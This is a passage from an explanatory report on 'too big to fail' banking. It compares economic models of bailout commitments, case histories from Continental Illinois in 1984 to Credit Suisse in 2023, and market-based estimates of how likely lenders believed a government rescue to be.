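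If the poor project paid back only $9 million, the second loan would lose money too. The lender would refuse to make it, and borrowers with poor projects, knowing this, would not apply. The problem comes from projects that are bad overall but worth finishing once started. It can arise even if nobody outside the project depends on it, because the money already spent is enough to make refusal the worse choice.

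### Where the models disagree

The models differ on whether size matters. Chari and Kehoe (2009), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency and Optimal Regulation*, describe firms whose managers work harder because they fear bankruptcy. When many firms are near bankruptcy, their lenders are tempted to spare them, and the government is tempted more strongly because it also cares that forced sales will lower the value of healthy firms' assets. Their remedy includes a cap on the size of firms. In Farhi and Tirole's model, breaking up banks achieves nothing, because ten small banks without reserves need as much help as one large one. They allow an exception if a large bank's failure does more damage per dollar invested, or draws enough extra press coverage to increase the pressure for a bailout. Pastén (2011), in *Time-Consistent Bailout Plans*, adds that banks could get around a cap by creating new banks.

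They also disagree about which banks want to copy others. In Farhi and Tirole's model, all banks want to fail together. Acharya and Yorulmazer find that when one bank is much larger than the other, the small one copies and the large one tries to be different. The large bank can expect a rescue whatever happens to its neighbour, and if it survives alone it can buy the small one cheaply. The small bank could never afford the large one, so it gains nothing by surviving alone. Farhi and Tirole assume that a bank's managers are indispensable to its projects, so surviving banks are no better placed than anyone else to take over failed ones, and the large bank loses this reason to be different.

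A government that considers how a bailout will affect its future dealings will refuse more often, but how much this helps varies between models. Farhi and Tirole consider a central banker who might be tough or soft. A bailout reveals that he is soft, and the next generation of banks takes more risk, so even a soft central banker hesitates. But the damage to his reputation is the same whether he rescues two banks or twenty, so concern for his reputation is more likely to prevent a small bailout than a large one.

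In Chari and Kehoe's model, people who see one bailout expect bailouts forever after, and fear of this helps the government resist. Pastén repeats Farhi and Tirole's model over many generations of banks, and there repetition helps in a different way. Even without repetition, that model allows an outcome with no bailouts, because banks that expect none don't take the risks that would make one necessary. But a government that has promised small bailouts, or none, will give larger ones if banks have prepared for them. Pastén finds that with repetition, a patient government can rule out the worst of these outcomes, because it will keep to a more modest plan even when banks expect more.

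Romer and Rosenthal's vote roughly shows why patience affects the extreme cases first. With a fallback of 0, the reviewer loses nothing by refusing a proposal of 20, 3 points by refusing 17, and 8 points by refusing 12. If it values its standing with future proposers at 3 points, it will reject everything above 17. To keep its promise to reject everything above 11, it would have to value that standing at 9 points.

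Pastén also finds that if people expect smaller bailouts, the government has more to lose by breaking its word, which makes a promise of even smaller bailouts believable. He concedes that making a government more patient is difficult in practice.

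## What governments did when large banks were failing

A government with a failing bank has to decide separately about several groups, although the models in the previous section mostly treat a bailout as one decision. Shareholders normally lose first. Holders of junior bonds, who accepted a low place in the queue in return for higher interest, lose next. Senior creditors, such as ordinary bondholders and other banks, come after them, often alongside depositors whose balances exceed the insured limit. An insurance fund pays depositors below that limit. A government can save some of these groups and not others, and it can keep or dismiss the bank's managers. People call any of these combinations a "bailout", which makes it hard to tell whether a government kept its promise.

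### Continental Illinois, 1984

In the early 1980s the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures deposits and deals with failed banks, covered $100,000 per depositor and wanted larger depositors to bear some risk. In July 1982 Penn Square Bank in Oklahoma failed with $436 million in assets. It had made billions of dollars of speculative oil and gas loans and passed many of them on to bigger banks. According to *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the period, those banks pressed regulators to find an alternative to closing Penn Square and paying only the insured depositors, but they would neither put money into it nor give up their claims on it. The FDIC closed the bank and paid only the insured depositors, at least partly because a rescue would have exposed it to those claims and cost more.

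The FDIC then began a pilot scheme of "modified payoffs", in which uninsured depositors and other creditors received only the share of their claims that the agency expected to recover from the failed bank's assets. It hoped to extend the scheme to banks of every size.

Continental Illinois, in Chicago, was the seventh-largest US bank, with about $41 billion in assets at the end of 1983, according to *Origins of Too Big to Fail Policy*. It had bought $1 billion of Penn Square's loans, so Penn Square's failure hurt it badly. It had few ordinary savers and borrowed most of its money for short periods from large lenders, many of them abroad. In 1982 the heads of the central bank and of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, urged Continental's directors to change its management and lending policy. William Isaac, the FDIC's chairman at the time, recalled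 that the directors replied, "this will be the end of the bank and you will be to blame." They were using the bank's failure as a threat two years before it needed a rescue, and the regulators did not insist on the changes.

On 9 May 1984 Reuters asked Continental about rumours that it was heading for bankruptcy, and overseas depositors began withdrawing their money. By 11 May the bank had borrowed $3.6 billion from the central bank to replace lost deposits. A $4.5 billion loan package from 16 banks that weekend did not stop the withdrawals. *The Dilemma of Bailouts* quotes later testimony to Congress by the Comptroller, Todd Conover, that the alternative to a rescue could have been "a national, if not an international financial crisis". Regulators knew that bad loans to industrial companies, property developers and poorer countries had weakened many other large US banks, and that those banks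 might lose their funding in the same way.

On 17 May the FDIC promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and general creditors, whatever the size of their claims. The FDIC and a group of commercial banks put in $2 billion, and the central bank promised to meet any further need for cash. Regulators spent two months looking for a merger partner and found none. In July the FDIC bought $4.5 billion of bad loans, put in $1 billion of new capital, and removed the top managers and the board. Shareholders lost nearly everything. The parent company's bondholders avoided losses because their loan contracts prevented the FDIC from putting the capital directly into the bank.

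The rescue effectively ended the modified-payoff scheme. At a House hearing that September, Conover acknowledged that regulators would not let the eleven largest banks fail the way they let small ones fail, and Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that there was now a new kind of bank, called "too big to fail". Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* (2023) dates the phrase's common use to this crisis. The FDIC's historians consider the phrase inaccurate and prefer "too big to liquidate", since Continental's owners and managers did lose their bank.

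The rescue cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion, or 3 percent of Continental's assets, which is less than several later failures cost. Critics objected more to the unequal treatment than to the cost. Depositors with more than $100,000 had lost money when smaller banks failed, so large depositors now had a reason to move to bigger banks.

### The 1991 law and its escape clause

Even before 1991, the FDIC normally had to close a failing bank and pay off the insured depositors unless it expected an alternative to be cheaper. It could ignore the cost if it judged the bank "essential" to its community. It used this exception five times between 1971 and 1980, and for Continental it interpreted "community" much more broadly than the local area.

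In December 1991, Congress passed a law that narrowed this freedom and made supervisors intervene earlier in weak banks. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the FDIC must now estimate and document the cost of every possible way of dealing with a failed bank, then choose the cheapest. It can therefore pay uninsured depositors in full only when no other method costs less, for example when a buyer is willing to pay for a bank with all its deposits.

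The same law contains an escape clause, the *systemic-risk exception*. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) lists its conditions. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the central bank's board must recommend using it in writing. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then find that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the proposed action would avoid or reduce the harm. The Secretary must document the decision and notify Congress within three days. GAO reviews the decision, the failed bank's supervisor must account for its supervision, and the FDIC recovers any loss through a special charge on banks.

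These conditions make the exception slow to use and impossible to hide. But everyone who has to consent would share the blame if refusing led to a panic, so none of them has much reason to refuse. The charge on banks also makes it easier for officials to agree, because it spares taxpayers. Federal Reserve History's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991* quotes the judgment that the exception "preserves the potential for banks to be considered too big to fail". Regulators did not use it until 2008.

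### Lehman Brothers and AIG, September 2008

The 1991 law applies to banks with insured deposits, so it didn't cover Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, or American International Group (AIG), an insurer. No special law existed for winding up firms like these, and the fallback was ordinary bankruptcy. The government had also made no clear promise about bailouts. In March 2008 the central bank lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a smaller investment bank, and Bear Stearns's creditors lost nothing. But by September Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, was telling Wall Street that Lehman would get no public money.

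Officials expected Lehman's bankruptcy to do damage, and they spent the weekend of 13–14 September looking for a buyer. Bernanke, the central bank's chairman, said soon afterwards that officials also thought investors had had time to prepare. The last candidate, the British bank Barclays, dropped out when British regulators would not let it guarantee Lehman's trades without a shareholder vote.

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September, with $639 billion in assets. Its shareholders lost everything, and its unsecured creditors lost much of what they had lent. On Tuesday a money-market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer repay its investors a full dollar per share, and investors began pulling money out of similar funds. That evening the central bank agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in exchange for nearly 80 percent of the company. AIG had sold other financial firms protection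 against losses on mortgage securities, and those firms were paid in full. AIG's chief executive lost his job, and its shareholders kept about a fifth of the company.

Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010 that saving Lehman would have been illegal, because the central bank could lend only against adequate security and Lehman did not have it. AIG could offer its insurance subsidiaries as security. The economist Laurence Ball later examined Lehman's accounts and argued that it did have enough collateral and that politics better explains the refusal. If Bernanke is right, Lehman's failure is weak evidence about whether governments keep promises, since the government had no power to rescue it. The legal limit also could not have deterred Lehman's lenders, because they did not know it ruled out a rescue. The commission's majority concluded that the inconsistent treatment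 of these firms added to the panic.

Ten days after Lehman failed, regulators closed Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $307 billion in assets, and sold it to JPMorgan for $1.9 billion. Shareholders and many bondholders lost their money, but no depositor did, and the FDIC paid nothing. This is the largest bank failure in US history, and the 1991 law worked as Congress intended, although this required a buyer strong enough to absorb the whole bank.

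The government used the exception within days. To keep Wachovia, the fourth-largest US bank, from failing, the FDIC agreed to share losses on $312 billion of Wachovia's assets if Citigroup bought it. The FDIC withdrew when Wells Fargo offered to buy Wachovia without help. Citigroup then needed support, and the government agreed to cover part of any losses on $306 billion of its assets. The government never had to pay, and it received shares and warrants in return for the guarantee. Citigroup's existing shareholders kept a stake, and its depositors and creditors lost nothing.

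Officials also used the exception to guarantee new debt and business accounts at any bank that did not opt out, including healthy ones. None of the five uses in 2008 and 2009 involved a bank that the FDIC had taken over, although the Congressional Research Service thinks the exception was clearly meant for such banks. In 2010 Congress limited it to banks that the FDIC had taken over.

### Denmark, 2011

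Denmark guaranteed its banks' deposits and senior debts in October 2008 and let the guarantee expire two years later. Under the scheme that replaced it, a state company would take over a failing bank's business and keep it running while the bank's creditors bore the losses. In a letter about the scheme, the Danish Ministry of Economic and Business Affairs explained that senior creditors and large depositors could lose money, which would give them a reason to monitor their banks.

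Amagerbanken, a Copenhagen lender with heavy losses on property, failed over the weekend of 4–6 February 2011. According to *Årsrapport 2011*, the annual report of its successor, Amagerbanken af 2011, the bankers' association replied on Sunday afternoon that other banks would not cover the losses of depositors and lenders, and the main shareholder declined to put in more capital. The board signed the transfer and the bankruptcy petition the same day. A blog post, *AMAGERBANKEN* (2011), citing Bloomberg, put the initial loss for senior bondholders and uninsured depositors at about 41 percent. Lybeck, who has studied European bank failures, calls Denmark the first EU country to make senior bondholders take such losses.

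A second bank, Fjordbank Mors, failed in June with about $1.4 billion in deposits, and its senior creditors lost money too. The head of the Danish supervisor told Bloomberg, in *Denmark's FSA Says Biggest Banks Not at Risk After Bail-Ins* (2011), that lending between banks posed no substantial danger to the largest ones. But by then creditors were reluctant to lend to Danish banks under these rules. The policy could therefore raise borrowing costs for surviving banks, which had done nothing to cause the two failures.

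The government kept the scheme but made it easier to avoid. The *Annual Report 2011* of Finansiel Stabilitet, the state company that took over the failed banks, reports that from June the banks' guarantee fund could pay a "dowry" to a bank that took over a failing one and covered its senior creditors, and that an agreement in parliament widened this option in September. *Max Bank Tests Denmark's Consolidation Bill as Bail-In Shelved* (Wienberg, 2011) reports the first use of the new arrangement, at Max Bank in October. Another bank took the healthy parts with a subsidy from the fund, the state took some of the bad loans, shareholders lost their investment and the creditors lost nothing.

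Denmark kept its promise twice, then changed it between bank failures, when no bank was asking for help. Even before the change, the promise did not cover the largest banks. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Handling Distressed Banks* (2011) says that some banks were so important to the economy that neither the scheme nor liquidation would be desirable for them. Parliament set up a committee to decide what to do about those banks.

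### Banco Popular and the Veneto banks, 2017

After the crisis, large economies passed laws meant to let governments refuse to bail out big banks too. A 2014 European Union directive let authorities write off a failing bank's shares and bonds, or turn the bonds into new shares, and strictly limited the use of public money before shareholders and creditors had borne losses. It also required authorities to plan in advance for each bank's failure.

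Banco Popular, a Spanish bank with about €147 billion in assets, was running out of cash in early June 2017. On 6 June the European Central Bank determined that Popular would soon be unable to pay its debts (ECB, 2017). An independent valuation put its losses at €2 billion in the base case and €8 billion in a stressed one (summarised by CaixaBank Research). That night the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing large banks in the euro area, wrote off the shares and the riskiest bonds. It turned the next layer of bonds into new shares and sold them to the bank Santander for one euro (European Parliament, 2017).

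Depositors could use their accounts the next morning, senior creditors lost nothing, and the Single Resolution Board (2017) announced that it had used no public funds. GlobalCapital concluded in *Children of the resolution*, its review of the case, that the process took less than a day and caused very little contagion. The former owners and bondholders asked whether ordinary insolvency would have left them better off, and the Single Resolution Board later decided that it would not. The authorities kept their promise, which was easier because Santander, a large and healthy bank, was ready to take over the whole business at once.

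Two failing banks in north-eastern Italy, Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca, were together less than half the size of Popular. They needed nearly €5 billion in new capital, according to the Financial Times' *Why Santander rescue of Banco Popular is a European test case* (2017). On 23 June the Single Resolution Board (2017) declined to use its powers on them. It found that neither bank provided critical functions and that their failure was unlikely to do significant harm to financial stability, so it left them to Italian insolvency law.

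This should have been the easy case, since refusing to rescue a bank does the least damage when few others depend on it. But two days later Italy provided about €4.8 billion in cash and up to €12 billion in guarantees to get another bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, to take over the healthy parts for one euro. The European Commission approved the aid because it accepted that liquidation without it would seriously disrupt the region's economy. Shareholders and junior bondholders lost their money, while senior creditors and depositors were protected.

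The two findings are legally compatible because one concerned the financial system and the other a regional economy. In practice, a bank could get public money for its regional importance even though it wasn't important enough for the strict rules. The following month, the consultancy KPMG compared these cases in *Single Resolution Board* (2017) and asked whether exceptions were becoming the norm. Italy was facing several weak banks at once, as it was also about to put public capital into a larger one, Monte dei Paschi di Siena.

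### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

By 2023 US deposit insurance covered $250,000 per depositor. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, had about $209 billion in assets, and few people thought it was too big to fail. After a run, regulators closed it on Friday 10 March. The FDIC announced that uninsured depositors would get part of their money the following week and a claim on the failed bank for the rest, as the 1991 law implied.

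That lasted two days. Officials feared that uninsured depositors at other banks would withdraw their money on Monday, and on Sunday regulators also closed Signature Bank in New York. The Treasury Secretary then invoked the systemic-risk exception, which let the FDIC guarantee every deposit at both banks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two banks held $231.1 billion in uninsured deposits in 2022. The FDIC projects that protecting those deposits will cost $16.7 billion, which it has charged to 110 other banks.

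Those figures imply that depositors would have lost about 7 cents per uninsured dollar, or more, because many had already withdrawn their money. A loss of that size would have been bad but probably bearable for most of them. Refusing to cover the losses was expected to do harm mainly through the reaction of depositors at other banks.

Shareholders and bondholders of both banks got no protection, and the managers lost their jobs. The Congressional Research Service says the guarantee may have prevented a wider run. It also notes that the failure of two mid-sized banks, taken alone, posed little risk to the economy, and that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals. It warns that officials with broad emergency powers may have "itchy trigger fingers". No one can know what would have happened without that weekend's guarantee. Uninsured depositors elsewhere learned that the exception could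 cover a bank that almost nobody had thought too big to fail.

### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Switzerland had prepared to refuse a bailout more thoroughly than most countries. Its too-big-to-fail law dated from 2012, and its regulator, FINMA, had worked with foreign regulators on a plan for Credit Suisse, the second-largest Swiss bank. Under the plan, FINMA would write off the existing shares and convert tens of billions of francs of bonds into new shares. The bank would stay open with new owners and more capital.

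Credit Suisse had suffered years of losses and scandals, and customers were leaving quickly when the US bank failures unsettled markets. The news site cash.ch describes what followed in *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader*. On 15 March FINMA and the central bank stated that Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements, and the central bank offered it cash. On 16 March the government issued an emergency ordinance to allow more lending. On 19 March the authorities announced that UBS, the largest Swiss bank, would take over Credit Suisse.

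Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said later that month that carrying out the plan would probably have triggered an international financial crisis. The case for her view is that Credit Suisse had enough capital by the official measures but was losing its customers' trust. Turning bonds into shares would have added capital without necessarily stopping the withdrawals. No country had tried this on a bank of Credit Suisse's size and international reach, and converting bonds held by American investors raised questions under US securities law. Doing it a week after the US failures might also have led bondholders of other banks to sell. A takeover by UBS, by contrast, offered customers a sound owner by the time markets opened on Monday.

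The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, concluded later that year that the plan could have been carried out instead. The authorities had judged it riskier than the merger. This is the clearest case here of a government that had prepared a way to refuse a bailout but did not trust it enough to use it.

UBS paid 3 billion francs for Credit Suisse, and the Swiss government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of losses and backed emergency loans of up to 100 billion francs, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. Credit Suisse drew 168 billion francs in emergency cash in March 2023 and later repaid it, and UBS gave up the state guarantees within months. Depositors and senior creditors lost nothing. Shareholders got something from the sale, but the Swiss regulator, FINMA, wrote off all 16.5 billion francs of the bank's riskiest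 bonds, known as AT1. This reversed the usual order, in which shareholders lose their money before bondholders do.

Bondholders have since challenged the write-off in court. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court annulled it. According to Mondaq's *The Swiss Federal Administrative Court Has Annulled FINMA's Decision*, the court found that no event had triggered a write-off under the bonds' terms, since Credit Suisse still had enough capital, and that the ordinance behind the decision was unconstitutional. Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*, a lawyers' summary, explains that FINMA and UBS appealed to the Supreme Court, which suspended the ruling in the meantime. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) noted that the appeal was still pending in October 2026. According to SRF's *Credit-Suisse-Notübernahme*, a US appeals court ruled in July 2026 that bondholders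 claiming about $370 million could not sue Switzerland in the United States, because the country had acted as a regulator.

The managers lost their case, whereas the bondholders had won their first ruling. The finance ministry had cancelled unpaid bonuses for the executive board and cut them by half for the rank below and by a quarter for the rank below that. In September 2026 the Supreme Court upheld this, reasoning that billions in public support had made the rescue possible. The measures took an average of 68,000 francs from people who had received about 1.4 million francs in cash in their last year.

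The Swiss parliament has been trying to make it easier to refuse the next bailout. In September 2026 the upper house voted 29 to 16 to make UBS fund 90 percent of its stakes in foreign subsidiaries with its shareholders' money, so that losses abroad would not deplete the parent's capital, according to APA's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). A lower-house committee agreed on 24 November by 13 votes to 12. UBS would need another $16 billion in capital to comply, according to Reuters' *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS*, or $18 billion including the rest of the package, according to Reuters' *Schweizer Parlamentsausschuss fordert dickere UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026). The full lower house planned to debate the measure in December.

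UBS says the rule would make it less competitive, and people close to the bank told Reuters that it was studying whether the cost would justify moving its headquarters abroad. The merger has strengthened UBS's bargaining position. In 2023 Switzerland could avoid using its plan because it had a second big bank to take over the first, an option it no longer has.

### When the promise held

The table leaves out the smaller Danish failures and the programmes open to all banks. "Large depositors" are those above the insured limit.

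| Case | Assets, approximately | Shareholders | Senior creditors and large depositors | Other banks at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Square, 1982 | $0.4 billion | Lost | Shared losses | Several big lenders exposed to it |
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | $41 billion | Lost nearly all | Protected | Many large ones weak |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | $639 billion | Lost | Creditors lost heavily | Many large ones weak |
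| AIG, 2008 | $1 trillion | Kept about a fifth | Creditors protected | Many large ones weak |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | $307 billion | Lost | Depositors protected, many bondholders not | Many weak, but a strong buyer |
| Amagerbanken, 2011 | Under $10 billion | Lost | Shared losses | Small ones weak, largest sound |
| Banco Popular, 2017 | €147 billion | Lost | Protected, without public money | Strong buyer |
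| Veneto banks, 2017 | €60 billion | Lost | Protected, with public money | Another large Italian bank weak |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | $209 billion | Lost | Depositors protected, bondholders not | Several regional ones weak |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | 530 billion francs | Received 3 billion francs | Protected | US banks failing, but a strong buyer |

Governments refused public support in about half of these cases. The true refusal rate is much higher, because people are more likely to remember dramatic rescues. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *FDIC Chair Discusses Three Financial Crises and Lessons for the Future* counts more than 1,600 US bank failures between 1980 and 1994, and most were too small for anyone to consider an exception. According to the FDIC, only 1 percent of the institutions that failed from 1986 to 1994 had more than $5 billion in assets, but they caused 23 percent of its insurance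 fund's losses.

Size explains only some of the pattern. Penn Square and Amagerbanken were both small, and their senior creditors and large depositors shared losses. But the Veneto banks received public money and Banco Popular did not, though it was more than twice their size. Lehman also received none, though it was about fifteen times the size of Continental, which was rescued.

The condition of other banks seems to matter at least as much. Continental, AIG, the Veneto banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse all got help when other banks were weak or failing. Brown and Dinc found the same pattern in emerging markets. Lehman is the main exception, and the government changed course the next day by rescuing AIG. Refusals worked smoothly for two big banks, Washington Mutual and Banco Popular, and in both cases another bank was healthy enough to buy the failing one. Such buyers are scarcest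 when many banks are in trouble. A strong buyer was not enough for Credit Suisse, because UBS would not take on the whole risk without state support.

Shareholders lost all or most of their stake in nine of the ten cases, and managers usually lost their jobs. Governments have mostly kept their promise to let these two groups lose. Imposing losses on shareholders does little harm, because they can only sell their shares to somebody else, which takes no cash out of the bank. Depositors and short-term lenders can withdraw their money, and those at other banks can do the same when they see what happened. The promise to let depositors and short-term lenders lose money is therefore the hardest to keep, although it is meant to make them more cautious.

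## How far the promise was believed, and how banks responded

People who lend to a bank accept a lower interest rate if they think the government would protect them from losses. Economists have used these rates to estimate how many lenders believed the promise to let big banks fail, and whether the reforms after 2008 changed their minds.

### Working out the expected chance of a rescue

Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of defaulting in the next year, and its lenders would lose half their money if nobody rescued it. Lenders who expected no rescue would want about 1 percentage point more interest than safe government debt pays, because 2 percent of 50 percent is 1 percent. If the bank pays only 0.1 points more, its lenders are acting as if only one default in ten would cost them anything. They therefore put the chance of a rescue at 90 percent:

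chance of rescue = 1 − extra interest ÷ (chance of default × loss without a rescue)

The discount is 0.9 points, which saves the bank $900 million a year on $100 billion of debt.

Only the extra interest is easy to observe, and the implied chance of a rescue depends heavily on the other figures. If the bank's true chance of default were 0.2 percent, the same 0.1 points would be fair payment for the risk, and its lenders would be expecting no rescue. Large banks may also borrow cheaply because investors can resell their bonds easily. If this is worth 0.05 points to lenders, they are charging 0.15 points for the risk of loss, and the implied chance of a rescue is 85 percent. Any study of the discount has to account for these rival explanations.

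The formula also shows that small changes in belief can move prices a lot. If lenders come to think a rescue is 80 percent likely instead of 90 percent, the extra interest doubles.

### Large US banks before and after Lehman

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, follow six of the largest US banks from 2001 to 2022 instead of comparing large banks with small ones. They estimate how close each bank was to insolvency from its accounts and the prices of its debt, shares and share options. At the same risk of insolvency, the banks paid roughly 170 percent more for wholesale debt (money borrowed from professional investors) after the financial crisis than before it.

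*Still too big to fail?* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, reports that prices before the crisis implied only about a 5 percent chance that the government would let creditors of a very large insolvent bank lose money. That chance rose to about 10 percent after the crisis and later to as much as 20 percent. The model's average estimate of the chance of a rescue is still roughly 87 percent.

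The banks had also become safer, which should have made their debt cheaper. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, reports that their capital rose from $297 billion before the crisis to $997 billion, yet the yearly cost of insuring their debt against default rose from about 0.25 percent to about 1 percent. Berndt and her colleagues also account for changes in how much investors charge to bear insolvency risk, and conclude that lower expectations of a bailout are the simplest explanation. The Forum cites this as evidence that the implicit guarantee has weakened, but its summary leaves out the 87 percent.

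In *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, Falasconi (2026) studies 48 US banks from 2000 to 2024. He estimates the chance of default from put options, which give their holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price. If that price is far below the current share price, the option pays off only if the bank collapses, so its cost shows how likely investors think a collapse is. Dividing the cost of insuring the bank's debt by this chance gives the loss creditors expect in a default, which averaged about 11 percent of their money in 2000–2007 and about 21 percent in 2010–2019.

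Creditors might expect to lose more because they doubt a rescue or because the bank's assets have worsened. Falasconi separates the two by looking at the chance of default. Worse assets should raise it, while doubts about a rescue should lower it, because creditors charge more and the bank then borrows less. After 2010 the cost of insurance stayed high although the chance of default had returned to its old level, which points to doubts about a rescue.

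In his model, the extra interest that large US banks paid rose by 34 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Lower expectations of a bailout added 28 and worse assets added 18, while stricter capital rules subtracted 12. When he also removes the effect of changes in how easily the options and insurance contracts trade, the expected losses barely change after 2011.

These estimates differ on how likely a rescue seemed, but much less on how far doubt about a rescue grew. In an earlier version of the Berndt paper, which Duffie (2020) describes in *Still Too Big to Fail?*, the chance of a rescue fell from 65 percent to about 20 percent. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

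| Estimate | Chance of rescue before the crisis | Chance of rescue afterwards | Growth in the chance of no rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffie, earlier version | 65% | About 20% | 2.3 times |
| Berndt and colleagues, published version | 95% | 87% on average | 2.6 times |
| Falasconi, to 2013 | 94% | 75% | 4.2 times |
| Falasconi, later years | 94% | About 85% | 2.5 times |

The formula suggests why. If an economist assumes that creditors would lose twice as much without a rescue, the same prices imply half the chance of no rescue, both before and after the crisis, so the ratio between the two chances stays the same. The conclusion that the perceived chance of no rescue more than doubled is therefore reasonably safe, but estimates of its current level are much less so.

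Other researchers found no such change, or a change in the opposite direction. Anginer (2014), testifying to the US Senate's banking committee, compared the borrowing costs of large financial firms with those of large firms in other industries. He also compared bonds from the same bank with and without an explicit government guarantee in a period after the crisis, so differences in bank safety could not explain a gap in their prices. He concluded that the 2010 Dodd–Frank Act, the main US reform law, had not significantly changed investors' expectations of a rescue, partly because Congress could amend it or the central bank could disguise a rescue as lending to a whole group of firms.

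Hett and Schmidt measured how closely the prices of a firm's bonds follow the price of its shares. When a firm gets into trouble, both should fall, but creditors who expect a rescue have less reason to sell. By this measure, lenders' attention to risk weakened after the rescue of Bear Stearns and almost disappeared after Lehman failed. Falasconi, however, finds that the expected chance of a rescue dropped around the time of Lehman's failure. Investors may have learned from Lehman that the government could refuse a rescue, and from the rescue of AIG a day later that it would not want to refuse again. Estimates for the following decade depend less on those few weeks.

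### Insurance against one bank and against all of them

Investors can buy put options on a single bank or on an index of the whole financial sector. Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016), in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, used the price difference between the two to test whether investors expected the government to save the sector as a whole.

Suppose two banks' shares cost $100 each. One investor buys a separate put on each bank, paying out for any fall below $50. Another buys a single put on the pair, paying out for any fall in their combined value below $100. If one bank's shares become worthless and the other's stay at $100, the first investor receives $50 and the second receives nothing. If both become worthless, each investor receives $100. The separate puts are therefore worth more only because banks sometimes collapse alone. When banks become more likely to collapse together, as they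 did in 2007–2009, the price gap should shrink.

In the 2011 version of their paper, Kelly and colleagues found that the gap instead grew. For options that pay out only after a very large fall, it went from 0.8 cents per dollar insured before the crisis to 3.8 cents during it. Insurance against a collapse of the whole sector had become oddly cheap, as it would if investors expected the government to step in when all the banks were falling but not when only one was. In their model, this guarantee accounts for as much as half of the financial sector's value during the crisis.

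Greater bank safety could not easily explain this pattern, because the same banks are on both sides of the comparison. Kelly and colleagues also considered whether the sector options were mispriced or hard to trade, or whether buyers doubted that the sellers could pay. They point out that the anomaly was specific to the financial sector, while a general breakdown in option markets would presumably have affected other industries too.

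Put options protect shareholders, who lost most of their money in nearly every rescue described in the previous section. The two findings are compatible if investors expected broad measures, such as the 2008 guarantees of new bank debt, to keep most bank shares from becoming worthless even while shareholders in the worst banks lost everything.

Investors had some reason to expect help when many banks were in trouble, because the governments in Brown and Dinc's study were less likely to close a failing bank when other banks were weak. Weak banking systems often coincide with recessions or panics, which could themselves make a government hesitate, but the result held after Brown and Dinc controlled for economic conditions, financial crises, the size of the failing bank and the danger of the failure spreading. The effect was stronger for larger banks. The evidence comes from poorer countries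 in the 1990s, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its strength in the United States or Europe.

### The international evaluation

After the crisis, the G20 governments agreed to make their largest banks hold more capital and debt that could absorb losses, and to prepare ways of winding them up. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) estimated that these banks could still borrow more cheaply than others. Their advantage had shrunk since governments began carrying out the reforms around 2012, but it was at least as large as before the crisis. It tended to be smaller in countries that had gone further with the reforms. The Board warned against reading this as cause and effect, because other rules and very low interest rates arrived at the same time.

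One of its methods compares share returns. Investors should accept lower returns on a firm they expect the government to protect, but very large firms may also have lower returns because of economies of scale or bargaining power. To reduce this problem, the Board's technical addendum compares the most systemically important financial firms with other large financial firms rather than with small ones. By this measure, the subsidy fell in the United States and Europe but not in other regions.

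The funding advantage was as large as before the crisis. If lenders had become less sure of a rescue, part of the explanation may be that they also thought default more likely, which makes a possible rescue worth more. Suppose lenders in 2006 saw a 0.5 percent chance that a bank would default, a 95 percent chance of rescue if it did, and a 50 percent loss without one. The expected rescue would be worth about 0.24 percentage points of interest to the bank. If they later put the chance of default at 1 percent and the chance of rescue at 87 percent, it would be worth about 0.44 points, even though a rescue seemed less likely. The Board thinks that prices before the crisis understated risk and may be a poor benchmark.

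This probably isn't the whole explanation, because in Falasconi's data the chance of default had returned to its earlier level. The choice of comparison also matters, since the Board compares large banks with other banks, while Berndt and her colleagues compare them with their own past. Even so, some disagreement remains. Falasconi finds that before the crisis, creditors of the most important banks expected smaller losses than creditors of other banks, but after 2010 they expected larger ones.

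The Board's other evidence suggests that lenders took the new rules seriously. A large bank usually consists of a parent company and the subsidiaries that deal with customers, and the reforms aim to put losses on the parent's creditors so that the subsidiaries can keep operating. Investors now treat the parent's debt as riskier. Credit rating agencies have stopped assuming government support in several countries, though they still consider a bailout more likely in the Middle East, Latin America and most of Asia.

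The funding advantage tended to rise again in 2020, during the pandemic. Falasconi finds a similar pattern in which banks' chance of default jumped but the cost of insuring their debt rose only modestly. Companies outside finance show no such pattern. Governments were supporting whole economies, so investors could reasonably think that no large bank would fail, even if their view of ordinary years had not changed.

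Hellwig (2021) responded to the Board's draft in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*. He argued that too big to fail "is still with us" and that the Board had taken too narrow a view of what bank capital does. For example, a well-capitalised bank has less need to sell assets after a loss, which protects other banks that hold the same assets.

### Whether banks took more risk

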